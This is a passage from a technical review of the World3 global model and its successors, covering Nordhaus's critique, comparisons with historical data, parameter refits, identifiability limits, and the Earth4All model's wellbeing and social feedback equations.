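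Nordhaus had another objection, which would apply even if World3 included technical progress. He argued that nonlinear models can be too sensitive for anyone to trust their long-run results, and illustrated this with a model in which land is the only limit. Each generation of workers consists of the previous generation's children, births rise with output, and extra workers add less and less to output. In units where births equal output, the model is a single equation:

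L(next generation) = aL − bL²

When a and b are both 3.5, the population grows and then oscillates regularly. When a is 4.0 and b is 4.1, it becomes chaotic. It never settles into a pattern, and a tiny difference in the starting value eventually produces a completely different path.

This chaos depends on features that World3 lacks. In the chaotic case, the workforce falls from 0.975 units to 0.0024 in one generation, a drop of more than 99%. This happens because workers beyond a certain number reduce total output, here almost to zero, and because no one works for more than one generation. World3 has overlapping age groups, and its population changes gradually.

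World3 has enough stocks for chaos to be mathematically possible, but most of Heath and colleagues' million runs kept the shape of the standard run. Nordhaus's example is a good reason to test nonlinear models thoroughly, but not evidence that World3 is chaotic.

His growth equation is sensitive in a more relevant way. Incomes rise forever if productivity growth is even slightly above 0.25% a year and shrink forever if it is slightly below. But the effect is slow. After a century, productivity growth of 0.2% a year leaves people 6% poorer, and growth of 0.3% leaves them 6% richer.

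### The $350 target

*Beyond the Limits* described a stable world with industrial output of $350 per person a year. It equated this with South Korea's level in 1990 and said that, with less corruption and military spending, people could live as comfortably as the average European. Nordhaus replied that South Korea's income per person was $7,190, and that $350 would give everyone the living standards of Somalia or Chad.

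Dennis Meadows told Nordhaus that the figure should have referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted this to a national income of about $1,900 per person in 1990. Average income in the rich countries was $20,170, so the target was still too low, by a factor of 11 instead of 58. He also objected that the run held industrial output constant, not consumption.

Nordhaus's comparison was too harsh, because he treated industrial output as the whole of national income, while World3 counts food and services separately. But the target looks low even by World3's own measure. Wolfram's *Scenario_1*, which lists the parameters of the 2004 version, puts the world's industrial output in 1970 at $790 billion, or about $220 per person. The American figure was about $1,600. Meadows's correction does not fit the model either. Consumption accounts for 43% of industrial output, so $350 of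 consumer goods would require industrial output of about $810 per person, more than twice the level in the run.

The error does not affect whether World3 collapses, but it matters for the book's advice. Readers who thought they were choosing a European standard of living would have been choosing a much lower one.

### Technology that responds to scarcity

Nordhaus wrote that both versions of World3 ruled out continuing technical change. That is true of the main run but not of every run in the 1992 book. In its Scenario 10, society develops new technologies when it needs them. By 2100, these technologies have cut resource use per unit of industrial output by 80% and pollution by 90%, equivalent to steady improvements of about 1.5% and 2.2% a year. People in this run also have two children on average and limit their consumption. Population levels off at just under 8 billion, and half the original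 resources remain in 2100.

The 2004 version, World3-03, works in much the same way. Herrington describes it as the recalibrated 1992 model with two added variables. Wolfram lists measures of human welfare and humanity's ecological footprint among its parts.

In World3-03, the state of technology is itself a stock. For resources, let Z be the amount needed per unit of use, compared with the amount needed before the policy starts. Z begins at 1 and falls at a rate p:

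dZ/dt = −p × Z

p = 4% × (U / U* − 1), but never below 0 or above 4%

The model compares actual resource use with a target of 4.8 billion tonnes a year. Resource technology improves by 2% a year when use is 50% above the target, and by 4% when use is at least double the target. Insight Maker's *Clone of The World3-03 Model with Scenario Description* gives 4% as the setting in the runs with technology. In the main run the setting is zero, so scarcity produces no improvement. Pollution technology starts when pollution exceeds 1.2 times its 1970 level, and farming technology starts when food per person falls below twice the subsistence level.

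New technology takes 20 years on average to come into use. Suppose industry grows by 3% a year, and technology that saves 4% a year starts to develop now. If each improvement works at once, total resource use falls by about 1.1% a year, and all future use adds up to 89 times this year's amount. If every improvement arrives exactly 20 years late, use first rises by 81%, and the total comes to 188 times this year's amount. The 110-year supply that World3 had left in 1990 would cover only the first total.

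Technology also requires capital. If cleaner and more efficient factories need 3.5 units of capital per unit of output instead of 3, capital growth in the earlier example falls from 4.6% a year to 2.9%. That slows depletion but leaves less output for consumers and for dealing with the next shortage.

Meadows and colleagues concluded that neither technology nor markets alone can prevent overshoot, because both respond late. They added that technology serves a society's goals, so a society that mainly wants growth will use it to grow until it overshoots. The argument about delay is sound where growth is fast and the limit is near, but weaker where prices rise or governments act well before a shortage.

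World3-03 can avoid a population decline before 2100 without restricting growth. It does so in OpenModelica's *SystemDynamics.WorldDynamics.World3.Scenario_6*, a translation of one of the 2004 runs, which assumes more resources and adds technologies to reduce pollution and erosion, raise crop yields and use resources more efficiently. None of the 1972 runs avoided a decline in that period with technology alone.

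When OpenModelica's run continues to 2500, however, about 10 billion people live in poverty, with a life expectancy of under 28 years and almost no industry. The target for resource use is probably part of the reason. In the model's equation, the technology stops improving once use falls to the target of 4.8 billion tonnes a year, even though the resource stock keeps shrinking. Even 2 trillion tonnes, twice the standard amount, would last only 417 years at that rate. Continued improvement would make the stock last longer.

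### How far the revision answers Nordhaus

In the revised World3, technology can keep improving at saving resources and reducing pollution, two of the things Nordhaus said could prevent decline. The revision does not add general productivity growth, so industry never produces more from the same capital. New technology raises the amount of capital needed per unit of output, although in reality an efficient machine is sometimes also cheaper. As in 1972, the model has no prices and no substitutes from outside the resource stock, and the modeller has to switch the technology on.

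Each side left out the process that the other considered most important. Nordhaus's equation has no delays, so it cannot overshoot, and he dismissed overshoot in a footnote as unsurprising in a model with so many equations.

In *Technology Benchmarks for Sustained Economic Growth*, Simons quantified the dispute by calculating how fast resource use per unit of output would have to fall for industry never to devote more than 10% of its effort to obtaining resources. He used the 1991 version of World3, with industrial growth set at fixed rates and population rising to about 10 billion by 2100.

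| Yearly industrial growth | Required yearly saving, smaller resource stock | Larger resource stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| 4% | 4.1% | 1.9% |

Simons estimated that the actual saving from 1970 to 1997 was roughly 2% a year. That is enough for 2% growth with the larger stock but not with the smaller one, and nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. The saving was also fairly new. The world's iron use per dollar of output rose 1% a year from 1950 to 1970, then fell 2.7% a year from 1970 to 1997.

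For pollution and food, recent rates of technological progress could easily support 2% industrial growth if erosion control and soil maintenance improved. Otherwise, technology would have to raise crop yields by 3.5% a year, on top of the gains from investment, compared with about 0.7% in the recent past. Simons assumed that the new technologies would arrive in time and at a reasonable cost, which Meadows and colleagues doubted.

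## World3 against the historical record, 2008 to 2026

Both sides of the dispute over technology argued from equations and cost estimates. By the 2000s, researchers could also compare World3's runs with what had happened since the model appeared. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the 1972 runs: the standard run, a run with comprehensive technology, and the stabilised world. He did not change the model, but only checked which run the data followed.

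### Turner's comparisons

Turner used the eight variables that *The Limits to Growth* had plotted. Governments count people, births and deaths, but nobody measures services, resources or pollution as World3 defines them. He needed proxies (measured quantities that stand in for a model variable) for these. He scaled most of the series to match the model's values in 1970.

| Variable | Data | Standard run compared with data in 2000 |
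|---|---|---|
| Population | UN estimates | Close |
| Birth and death rates | UN estimates | Both too high, so their errors cancel in the population |
| Food per person | Calories supplied | Within about 5% |
| Industrial output per person | UN index of industrial production | Within 15% |
| Services per person | Electricity use and literacy | Close to electricity use, well above literacy |
| Resources remaining | Energy resources, low and high estimates | About 5% below the low estimate |
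| Pollution | Carbon dioxide above its 1900 level | About 15% too high |

He measured the match in three ways. The error in value compares the model with the data in the final year. The error in the rate of change compares how far each moved over the last five years:

error in rate = (model's change − real change) / real change

The normalised root mean square deviation covers the whole period:

deviation = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of the data

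A model that was always 10% too high on a constant quantity would have a deviation of 0.1. Turner accepted errors of up to 20% in value and 50% in the rate of change because global data are rough. In the standard run, every variable except the death rate had a deviation below 20%.

The other two runs fitted much worse. In the comprehensive technology run, for example, services per person in 2000 were 35% above the electricity data and 80% above the literacy data. But both runs assume sweeping policies from 1975 that no government adopted, so their poor fit shows only that the world did not take those paths.

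Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended most of the data to 2010 and again found the standard run closest to the data. In that run, the industrial peak comes in 2015, the death rate starts to rise in about 2020, and population later falls by about half a billion per decade. Turner thought a collapse might be close because the industrial peak was so near, and asked whether the 2008 financial crisis was an early sign of it.

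### Branderhorst's four scenarios

Branderhorst's Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), repeated the comparison using World3-03, the 2004 version of the model. Turner supervised the thesis, and Branderhorst published it as a journal article in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington.

She added two variables to Turner's eight: human welfare, for which she used the UN's Human Development Index, and the ecological footprint, an estimate of the land needed to support people's consumption and absorb their waste. She also used more proxies, including plastic production for pollution and the remaining stocks of 21 metals for resources.

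Branderhorst compared four scenarios: the model's main run, a run with twice the resources, one with comprehensive technology, and a stabilised world. The run with twice the resources still collapses, because of pollution. In the comprehensive technology run, the cost of the new equipment causes only a moderate decline. Branderhorst counted how often each scenario was the closest match to the historical data, and did the same for the 1972 version of the model.

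| Scenario | World3-03, her data | 1972 version, her data | 1972 version, Turner's 2014 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main or standard run | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Double resources | 6 | not tested | not tested |
| Comprehensive technology | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Stabilised world | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No scenario close enough | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The World3-03 counts add up to 22 for ten variables because every scenario in a tie received a point. Branderhorst rejected her hypothesis that the main run would match best. She concluded that growth would probably halt within three decades, but that the data could not show whether a collapse or a milder decline would follow.

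The ranking depends on small differences. All four scenarios were within 3% of the actual welfare index. Comprehensive technology scored best on that variable only because its error in the rate of change was 42%, against 66% or more for the others. This measure is very sensitive to small differences when a quantity changes slowly. If the data rise from 100 to 101 in five years and the model rises from 100 to 102, the error in value is 1% but the error in the rate is 100%. For industrial output, Branderhorst awarded points to two scenarios whose rate errors were 62% and 64%, beyond her own limit. She warned that a few more years of data could reverse the result.

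Some variables did not match the data in any scenario. The death rate was rising in all four scenarios, but the actual death rate was still falling. Modelled pollution was about 60% above the carbon dioxide series, though it stayed within her limits for plastic.

### What a close match can show

World3-03's four scenarios lead to collapse, a mild decline or a stable world, but they differ little before 2020. Their curves for resources and pollution were still practically the same when Branderhorst's data ended, so data that matched one scenario matched all four.

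The tests are also easy to pass for any variable that grows smoothly. The world had 3.7 billion people in 1970 and was adding about 2%, or 74 million, a year. A straight line that adds 74 million people every year, without modelling food, industry or pollution, gives 5.9 billion for 2000 and 7.4 billion for 2020. The actual figures were about 6.1 and 7.8 billion. The line is 5% too low in 2020, the same error as the two best World3-03 scenarios. Over the five years to 2020, the line grows about 11% too slowly and the best scenario 25% too slowly.

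World3 deserves some credit that the line does not, because it calculates population together with food and industry. But its builders last recalibrated it to data up to about 1990, so the match before then is partly a result of that recalibration.

Carbon dioxide is a particularly weak test of World3's pollution stock, because a rise in carbon dioxide is no evidence that the long-lived toxic substances in that stock are accumulating at the same speed. It is also a poor proxy for the harm that pollution does in the model. In 1970, the air contained about 326 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly 26 more than in 1900. Turner linked a future level of 560 parts per million with about 2°C of warming and possibly dangerous climate change. That level is about 260 parts per million above the 1900 level, or ten times the 1970 excess. In World3, pollution at ten times its 1970 level directly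 shortens lives by 1%. So even if the pollution curve followed carbon dioxide exactly, the damage in the model could be very different from the actual damage.

### The defence from the whole system

Turner answers that World3's parts are too closely connected for a serious error to stay hidden. If the equations for capital were badly wrong, food, services and pollution would soon be wrong too, and several variables would miss the data at once. He later added that the original team had calibrated the model as a whole against data for 1900 to 1970. This did not make any single parameter more certain, but it limited the team to combinations that gave reasonable values for all outputs together. He also argued that a model as sensitive as the critics claimed could not have matched 40 years of new data.

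This defence works well for the part of World3 that produces growth but poorly for the part that ends it, because an error spreads only through links that are active. According to Turner, pollution at the level of 2000 reduced life expectancy in the model by about 0.2%. If the true effect were five times as strong, modelled life expectancy would have been less than 1% too high, and nothing else would have looked wrong.

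Turner accepted part of this. He called the agreement "not a complete validation" and said that someone would also have to verify the model's thresholds and other nonlinear assumptions. He then tried to do so for oil, using its energy return on investment (EROI), the energy that a field yields for each unit of energy spent on extraction. If machinery in the oil industry uses about as much energy per unit of capital as machinery elsewhere, then:

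share of capital used to obtain resources ≈ 1 / EROI

Estimates of oil's EROI were between 10 and 20, which means that 5 to 10% of the energy produced was used to obtain it. Turner assumed that about half of the world's conventional oil was gone, and at that level of depletion World3 allocates 10% of capital to obtaining resources. The figures agree reasonably well, which is better evidence for the model than a match between growth curves because it concerns the link that causes the collapse.

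It still covers only the start of the table, where the share of capital needed to obtain resources rises slowly. When 30% of the resource remains, half of World3's industrial capital goes to obtaining resources, which corresponds to an EROI of 2. No world figures exist for that stage. Conventional oil is also a small part of the resources the table describes, and it was much closer to half gone than the world's fuels as a whole.

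Turner also tested whether better extraction technology would prevent the collapse. He changed the table so that the share stayed low until only about a tenth of the resource remained. Growth continued for longer, but industrial output fell rapidly from about 2030, and population fell from about 2035, faster and further than in the standard run. The exact shape of the table therefore affects the date and speed of the collapse more than whether it happens, as long as the resource is finite and has no substitute.

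### The first refits

Comparing a model's output with historical data does not show whether a mismatch comes from the model's structure or its parameter values. Recalibration helps to separate the two. A computer searches for the parameter values that bring the model closest to the data, and any large error that remains is probably due to the structure or to a bad proxy.

Branderhorst discussed a 2015 refit of World3-03, in which researchers adjusted 16 constants using data from 1995 to 2012 on population, births, life expectancy, farmland, industry and services. They did this twice, once with resource use and pollution set to zero to remove the environmental limits, and once with both restored. The refit indicated that society had put more into services, food productivity and pollution control than the run with double resources assumed.

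| Constant | Original | Fitted without limits | Fitted with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per unit of industrial output | 3 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Capital per unit of service output | 1 | 0.579 | 0.577 |
| Lifetime of service capital | 20 years | 24.1 years | 24.0 years |
| Desired family size | 3.8 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| Delay in perceiving life expectancy | 20 years | 23.5 years | 28 years |

The two versions have almost identical economic constants, even though they describe worlds with opposite futures. The version with infinite resources and no pollution could fit the eighteen years of data about as well as the version with limits. The researchers therefore rightly chose not to run their refitted model into the future. They pointed out that nobody can recalibrate the physical limits before the world has reached them.

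They interpreted industry's higher capital requirement, 3.64 instead of 3, as a sign that companies had invested in cleaner and more efficient technology. That is one possible reason, but they fitted the model to output and had no data on the amount of capital, so anything else that made industry grow more slowly than in the model could also have raised the number.

### A refit that still collapses

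In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues refitted World3-03 and ran it forward. They varied 35 constants to fit eight data series, most of which covered 50 years. Their program tried about 60 values for each constant in turn, from half to one and a half times its starting value, while holding the others fixed. It then kept the single change that reduced the total error most and repeated the process from the improved set. Where a proxy and its model variable had different units, the researchers compared yearly percentage changes. They gave population the most weight in the total error.

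The total error fell by 18%, from 0.332 in the main run to 0.272. The errors for industrial output and pollution fell by more than 40%, but the errors for food and resources rose slightly, and the error for human welfare doubled.

| Constant | Listed original value | Refitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Average lifetime of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution appears | 20 years | 116 years |
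| Delay before health services take effect | 20 years | 38 years |
| Pollution generated, relative to the original | 1 | 1.53 |
| Share of working-age people in the labour force | 75% | 102% |
| Land that could be farmed | 3.2 billion hectares | 4.2 billion hectares |
| Initial resources | 1.0 trillion units | 1.3 trillion units |
| Time to develop urban and industrial land | 10 years | 0.5 years |

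The largest change reported for the refit is probably a mistake. Capital lasts 14 years in World3's standard run. If it lasted only two, capital would shrink by 38% a year in the example in the section on sensitivity, instead of growing. The refit's lifetime for capital is only 9% longer than 14 years.

The change in the pollution delay matters more. When the pollution generated by industry and farms grows by 4% a year, a delay of 116 years means that pollution appears at only about 6% of the rate at which it is generated, compared with about half for the original 20 years. Carbon dioxide had risen more slowly than pollution in the model, so a longer delay improved the fit by slowing the pollution curve. The 116-year figure therefore reflects the mismatch between carbon dioxide and toxic waste, and is hardly evidence of how long mercury takes to reach the sea. The problem is clearer in the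 labour figure, which implies more workers than people of working age.

In the refitted run, food production peaks higher and a few years later than in the main run. Industrial output also peaks higher, but slightly earlier, and pollution peaks about 50 years later. The refitted run still shows a collapse, which is caused by resource depletion and begins between 2024 and 2030. Like the 1972 team, Nebel and colleagues regarded the model as valid only until the collapse begins, and they did not trust the exact date of the peak.

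They reported that the index of industrial production was growing more slowly but had not yet turned down. In the 1972 standard run the decline begins in about 2015, so it was already late. They also pointed to falls in the human development and education indices and a rise in the death rate between 2019 and 2021. Those years include the Covid-19 pandemic, which World3 does not model, so these changes are weak evidence of resource depletion.

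The collapse still occurs after the parameter search, but this is less informative than it seems because the search changed only constants, not the table that links scarcity to the cost of resources. The search could enlarge the resource stock or slow its use, but it could not lower the cost of obtaining the last third.

The data also did not determine the size of the resource stock. A search that began from the main run's resources ended slightly below that amount, and one that began from twice as much ended about 30% above it. Nebel and colleagues found that their searches produced similar total errors, and that the main run fitted slightly better than the run with double resources, the reverse of Branderhorst's ranking for the same version of the model. Growth ends because of depletion in the main run and because of pollution in the run with double resources.

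### Fifty-four constants and 22 series

The refit by Costa-Alves and colleagues, from June 2026, is more thorough. It adjusts 54 constants at once to 22 series from 1960 to 2020, though some series are shorter. The quantity that it minimises is:

E(θ) = sum over all series and years of w × (model − data)²

Here θ is the list of constants and w is the weight of each series. The researchers weighted all 22 series equally. They replaced the straight lines in World3's tables with smooth curves, so that a computer could calculate exactly how E responds to a small change in each constant. The program then changes all the constants together in the direction that lowers E, and stops when no small change lowers it further. One search takes less than a minute, whereas fitting the population sector alone had taken over an hour with older methods.

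Such a search can stop at constants that fit better than any nearby values but worse than others farther away. Costa-Alves and colleagues therefore ran it from World3's original constants and from 15 other starting points spread across the permitted range. The search from the original constants reached an error of 0.826. The best of the other 15 reached 0.803, which is 3% lower.

The researchers took this as a sign that the original constants were already a strong first guess. That is plausible, but 0.826 is the error after the search had adjusted all 54 constants, and they did not publish the error of the original values. The two numbers do show that searches from different starting points can end at different sets of constants with nearly the same error, so more than one version of World3 fits the past about equally well.

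Population accounts for 14 of the 22 series and so dominates the result. These series overlap heavily, since the four age groups add up to the total population, and births per year equal the birth rate times the population. The fit is good, with total population and life expectancy both within about 5 or 6% of the data. The model also reproduces the fall in death rates followed by a fall in birth rates. This supports World3's account of population growth as incomes rise, but it has little bearing on depletion.

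In World3's capital sector, output per person grows too slowly after 2000. Costa-Alves and colleagues attribute this to the fixed capital-output ratio and the lack of productivity growth, which Nordhaus had criticised in 1992. They could not correct it by changing the model's constants. However, they compared industrial output per person with gross domestic product per worker, which includes services. The 2015 refit used separate data for industry and services, which showed that industry had grown more slowly than in World3 and services much faster. Part of the gap may therefore come from using gross domestic product per worker as a proxy, and World3 may be wrong about the split between industry and services as much as about overall growth.

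World3's resource stock is meant to include deposits that nobody has found yet, so it can only fall. The world's proved reserves of fossil fuels grew over the period because companies found fuel faster than they used it. Reserves can grow in this way while the total shrinks, so their past growth is no guide to the size of the total. The researchers left resources out of the fit and set the initial stock from the latest figure for proved reserves. That stock is likely to be too small because it leaves out undiscovered deposits.

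The search matched the rise in carbon dioxide but not the way oceans and forests absorb it, because World3 represents pollution as a single stock with a single rate of removal. The researchers suggest using an index of toxic chemicals as a better proxy, or replacing the pollution sector with a small climate model.

The paper contradicts itself on arable land. According to the results section, the model fails to reproduce the levelling off of arable land, but according to the discussion, it reproduces it well. The two sections also differ on whether pollution or capital fits worst. Until the paper is corrected, its arable land comparison is not evidence for or against the model.

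One finding supports Turner's case for treating the system as a whole. The researchers could see the effect of agricultural investment on deaths from hunger only when they estimated the constants for capital and population together, not when they fitted them separately. Another finding goes against him. They could not determine the effect of pollution on mortality from the data at all, because pollution stayed below the level at which that effect becomes noticeable in the model.

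### Why past data cannot fix the limits

A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. Suppose that changing a parameter has no effect on any variable in any year with data. The error E is then the same for every value of that parameter, and no search, however powerful, can choose between them. If the effect is small but not zero, there is a best value, but slight errors in the data can move it a long way. For n independent measurements, each with a typical error of σ, the uncertainty of the estimate is roughly:

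uncertainty ≈ σ / (effect of the parameter on each measurement × √n)

At the pollution level of 2000, pollution's direct effect on lifespan in World3 removes 0.2% of a 70-year life, or 0.14 years. With 20 measurements of life expectancy, each uncertain by one year because of everything else that affects health, the uncertainty in the strength of this effect would be 1 / (0.14 × √20), or about 1.6 times World3's value. The data would then allow any strength from zero to about four times World3's value. This range assumes that every other constant is known exactly, but in the actual refit 53 others vary as well, and better medicine could hide a stronger effect of pollution.

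The mine example from the start of the report shows the same difficulty with depletion. Doubling the resource raises the industry's capital after ten years by only 3%, from 15.5 to 16.0, a difference that ordinary measurement errors would hide. But it raises the later peak from 22.5 to 35.

A modeller can still get a definite answer from such data by fixing in advance the parts of the model that the data cannot determine. Costa-Alves and colleagues left every point in World3's 53 table functions unchanged to avoid fitting noise, which was sensible because the series are too few and too smooth to determine hundreds of extra numbers. But those tables mostly determine how strong the model's limits to growth are, so when a refitted model collapses, the collapse comes from 1970s assumptions combined with growth rates that the new data have improved.

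Costa-Alves and colleagues argue that overshoot and collapse follows from World3's feedback structure, not from tuning. This is largely true within World3, since most sets of constants lead to that outcome. Evidence on whether the world has the same structure would have to come from the historical record, but a limit that has not yet begun to act does not affect that record.

It is unclear when depletion should begin to show in the historical record. In World3, the cost of obtaining resources starts to climb when 60% of them are left. Turner's low and high estimates of the world's original energy resources were 60,000 and 150,000 exajoules, which left 76% and 91% in 2000. The world has since used very roughly 430 exajoules of fossil fuel a year. On the low estimate, about 58% remained in 2025, so the cost should have just begun to rise. On the high estimate, 84% remained, and at the present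 rate of about 500 exajoules a year, the cost would begin to rise in the 2090s.

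## System dynamics models of the world since World3

Historical data could not show how much of the world's resources remained or how costly the last of them would be to extract. Most later system dynamics models do not address that question. Earth4All leaves out minerals and focuses on whether people's lives will get better or worse. C-ROADS covers the climate, En-ROADS covers the energy system, and iSDG covers one country at a time. FeliX covers the whole world, with more detail on land and water. Other researchers have kept World3 and added the parts they needed.

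### Earth4All

Jorgen Randers, a member of the original World3 team, programmed Earth4All for *Earth for All*, a 2022 report to the Club of Rome. Earth4All followed Earth3, a regional model that ran to 2050. *Human well being in the Anthropocene limits to growth* explains that Earth3 took into account the United Nations' 17 development goals and nine planetary boundaries, limits on pressures such as global warming. Earth4All runs from 1980 to 2100 and treats the world as one region.

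*The Earth4All model of human wellbeing on a finite planet towards 2100* (Randers and Collste, 2022) examines what it would take to improve life for the "working majority", the people who spend most of what they earn within a year. The model divides people into these workers, who make up over 90% of most societies, and owners, who have money left to invest. This partly addresses the criticism that World3 had only one average person, but Earth4All still has one average worker for the whole planet.

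*The Earth4All scenarios* (Stoknes, Collste and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version. Its supplement lists 36 stocks, 326 constants and 12 modules, which include population, output, the labour market, public spending, finance, food, energy, climate and wellbeing. The population is divided into four age groups. In the model, everyone lives to the average life expectancy, so nobody dies before 60.

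Output follows a Cobb-Douglas function:

Q = Q₁₉₈₀ × (K / K₁₉₈₀)^0.3 × (L / L₁₉₈₀)^0.7 × A

K is capital, L is hours of labour and A is productivity. Labour can therefore replace capital, and technology keeps improving, as Nordhaus had wanted. Productivity grows by about 1% a year before 2022 and 1.3% afterwards, less some losses from warming and inequality. Growth of 1.3% a year alone would multiply output by 2.7 between 2022 and 2100.

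In Earth4All, environmental limits increase the labour and capital needed to produce the same amount of food or energy. The model omits minerals, which Randers and Collste planned to add later but didn't expect to change the course of wellbeing. Because minerals are missing, the continued growth of the model's economy isn't evidence that depleting them is harmless.

### Calibration by "global guides"

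Randers and Collste set many of the model's relationships by plotting data for ten regions from 1980 to 2020 against income per person and drawing a broad curve through the regional paths. They called this curve a global guide. Birth rates, for example, fall as regions get richer, although individual data points easily differ from the curve by 30%. The method assumes that people who reach a given income in the future will behave as others did at that income in the past.

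Following each region for 40 years gives better evidence than comparing countries at a single date, a method the Sussex group had criticised in World3. But the guides can shift as technology improves. For example, a region with an income of $30,000 per person in 1980 emitted more carbon dioxide per person than one that reached the same income later.

The model reproduces past population closely and several other series only roughly. Its taxes are about 22% of world output, compared with 17% in the data. Randers and Collste could have corrected a gap between modelled and actual output by changing one parameter, but they left the gap to remind users how coarse the model is. They estimated that any single value was uncertain by plus or minus 50% and regarded only the shapes of the curves as reliable.

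### The wellbeing index

Earth4All's main result is an index of average wellbeing, which the model calculates as:

wellbeing = ½ × (income + public spending) × inequality × warming × progress

Each term is a score. According to the equations that Stoknes and colleagues published, the scores for inequality and warming are:

inequality = 1 − 0.6 × (owners' income / workers' income / 0.5 − 1)

warming = 1 − 0.58 × (degrees above preindustrial − 1), but never below 0.2 or above 1

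Incomes here are totals after tax. The progress score is higher when wellbeing has recently been rising and more people take part in the labour force.

Randers and Collste wrote that extra income adds less and less to wellbeing, but in the published equation, doubling income doubles the income score. The equation gives the score as exp(0.5 + ln(income / 15)), with income in thousands of dollars, which simplifies to 1.65 × income / 15. If it multiplied the logarithm by 0.5 instead of adding 0.5, the score would rise with the square root of income, so each extra dollar would add less. The equation for public spending has the same form.

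Warming affects the index much more than it affects anything else in the model. The table compares 2.5°C of warming with the model's 2022 level of 1.35°C, if nothing else changes.

| Quantity | Direct effect of warming from 1.35°C to 2.5°C |
|---|---|
| Productivity | −9% |
| Life expectancy | −2% |
| Wellbeing index | −75% |

The fall in the index therefore mostly reflects a judgement about how bad warming is, and only a small part comes from simulated damage to health or the economy. That judgement may be reasonable, since the model leaves out many kinds of climate damage. But the warming score stays at its minimum of 0.2 beyond about 2.4°C, so 4°C of warming lowers the index no more than 2.5°C does, except through its effects on the economy.

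Whether the wellbeing index rises or falls can depend on the weight given to warming, which is not based on any measurement. If income and public spending rise by 50% while warming goes from 1.35°C to 2°C, and the other scores stay the same, the index falls by 21% with the published weight of 0.58 but rises by 19% with half that weight. Randers and Collste said that changing the weights affects the level of the index more than its shape over time, but this example suggests otherwise.

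### Social tension and trust

Earth4All's most unusual feature is a feedback from wellbeing to politics. When wellbeing stops improving, social tension rises and governments take longer to carry out reforms:

tension = 1 − 15 × (yearly growth of wellbeing − 0.02)

reform delay = 30 years × (2 − trust / 0.6) × (tension / 1.3)

Trust lies between 0 and 1. It rises with public spending as a share of output until that share reaches 30%, and falls once owners' total income exceeds 60% of workers' total income. It takes about ten years to adjust to these changes.

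If wellbeing grows by 2% a year and trust is 0.8, tension is 1 and a reform takes about 15 years. If wellbeing falls by 1% a year and trust is 0.4, tension is 1.45 and the same reform takes about 45 years. Slow reform lets wellbeing fall further, completing a reinforcing loop. Randers and Collste thought this loop could lead to social breakdown in some regions. They also reported that their team disagreed about whether environmental damage was likely to cause a global collapse before 2100.

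### Two scenarios

The team used these equations to build two main scenarios. In Too Little Too Late, governments keep making decisions as they did from 1980 to 2020. In Giant Leap, they begin five "turnarounds" in 2022, on poverty, inequality, women's empowerment, food and energy.

| Result | Too Little Too Late | Giant Leap |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 | 25% lower | About 90% lower |
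| Warming | Well above 2°C | Below 2°C, falling slightly by 2100 |
| Children wanted per woman in the long run | About 2 | About 1.5 |
| End of poverty | About 2080 | 2050 |
| Wellbeing | Falls until about 2050, then stays low | Rises in the long run |

The poverty line here is $15,000 of output per person a year, close to the world average in 2020. In the 2022 version of Giant Leap, wellbeing holds steady for 30 years before it rises, but in the 2025 version it starts to rise in the 2020s.

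Randers and Collste estimated that the turnarounds would require moving 2 to 4% of the world's labour and capital into less profitable work. The richest tenth of people receive half of all income, so an extra tax of 4 to 8% on that income could pay for the shift. The modellers considered such a tax unlikely.

### What separates the scenarios

The two scenarios use the same equations and differ in about two dozen settings, including these:

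| Setting | Too Little Too Late | Giant Leap |
|---|---|---|
| Government debt cancelled | 0 | 10% |
| Owners' share of extra taxes | 50% | 80% |
| Extra cut in the number of children wanted | 0 | 20% |
| Regenerative farming | 10% | 50% |
| Renewable share of electricity | 50% | 100% |
| Carbon dioxide sources with capture and storage | 20% | 90% |
| Carbon dioxide removed from the air each year | 0 | 8 billion tonnes |
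| Maximum extra productivity growth from imported technology | 0 | 0.5% a year |

Carbon capture has a large effect on the temperature result. Eight billion tonnes is a quarter of the carbon dioxide that energy and industry emitted in 2020, according to the model. In 2022 Randers and Collste wrote "(unrealistic?)" beside this assumption and said that warming would be much greater without it. Stoknes and colleagues later called the five turnarounds technically plausible but politically unlikely.

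The economy grows faster in Giant Leap than in Too Little Too Late. Randers and Collste attributed this to higher investment, but part of the difference comes directly from the productivity setting. At an average income of $16,000, the published equation adds 0.47 percentage points to yearly productivity growth of about 1.3%. This addition shrinks as incomes rise and disappears at $30,000.

The fall in family size is also an input. At high incomes, parents in the model want 1.2 children. The modellers apply a multiplier that climbs to 1.6 by 2100, to bring the results closer to a standard middle-of-the-road scenario in climate research. This raises the number to 1.9, and Giant Leap's 20% cut lowers it to 1.5. In the model, taxes pay for women's education and health, but the model does not calculate how much this spending reduces births.

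Stoknes and colleagues described their changes to fertility and mortality as slight, but a 60% increase in desired family size is large and shows how uncertain the model's population figures are. *People and Planet* (Callegari and Stoknes, 2023) used Earth4All to project a peak of 8.8 billion people around mid-century, a figure some critics considered too low.

Tension and trust contribute less to the contrast than their prominence suggests. They change how quickly policies such as carbon removal take effect, but the modeller chooses whether the world adopts those policies. More than half of the settings are zero in Too Little Too Late, so there is little reform for tension to delay. Stoknes and colleagues acknowledged that the model only partly explains policy change.

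### The evidence for the social feedbacks

The social equations rest on very little data. The model's five main data sources cover population, national accounts, energy, emissions and development indicators, and none is a survey of trust. Randers and Collste had no historical series for their inequality index either, so they compared it with the Gini index, which had also risen. The strengths of the social links are mostly round numbers, such as the 15 in the equation for tension. Studies that link inequality to distrust may support the direction of an effect, but they don't show that a reform takes 45 years instead of 15.

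Earth4All has published outside comments on the model, with a reply each from the modelling team and Randers. The initiative generally holds that a model cannot predict the future and can only show what follows from its assumptions. Stoknes and colleagues call the link between inequality, trust and government capacity a hypothesis. They say the model is most useful for improving general understanding and recommend more research on social dynamics and climate damage.

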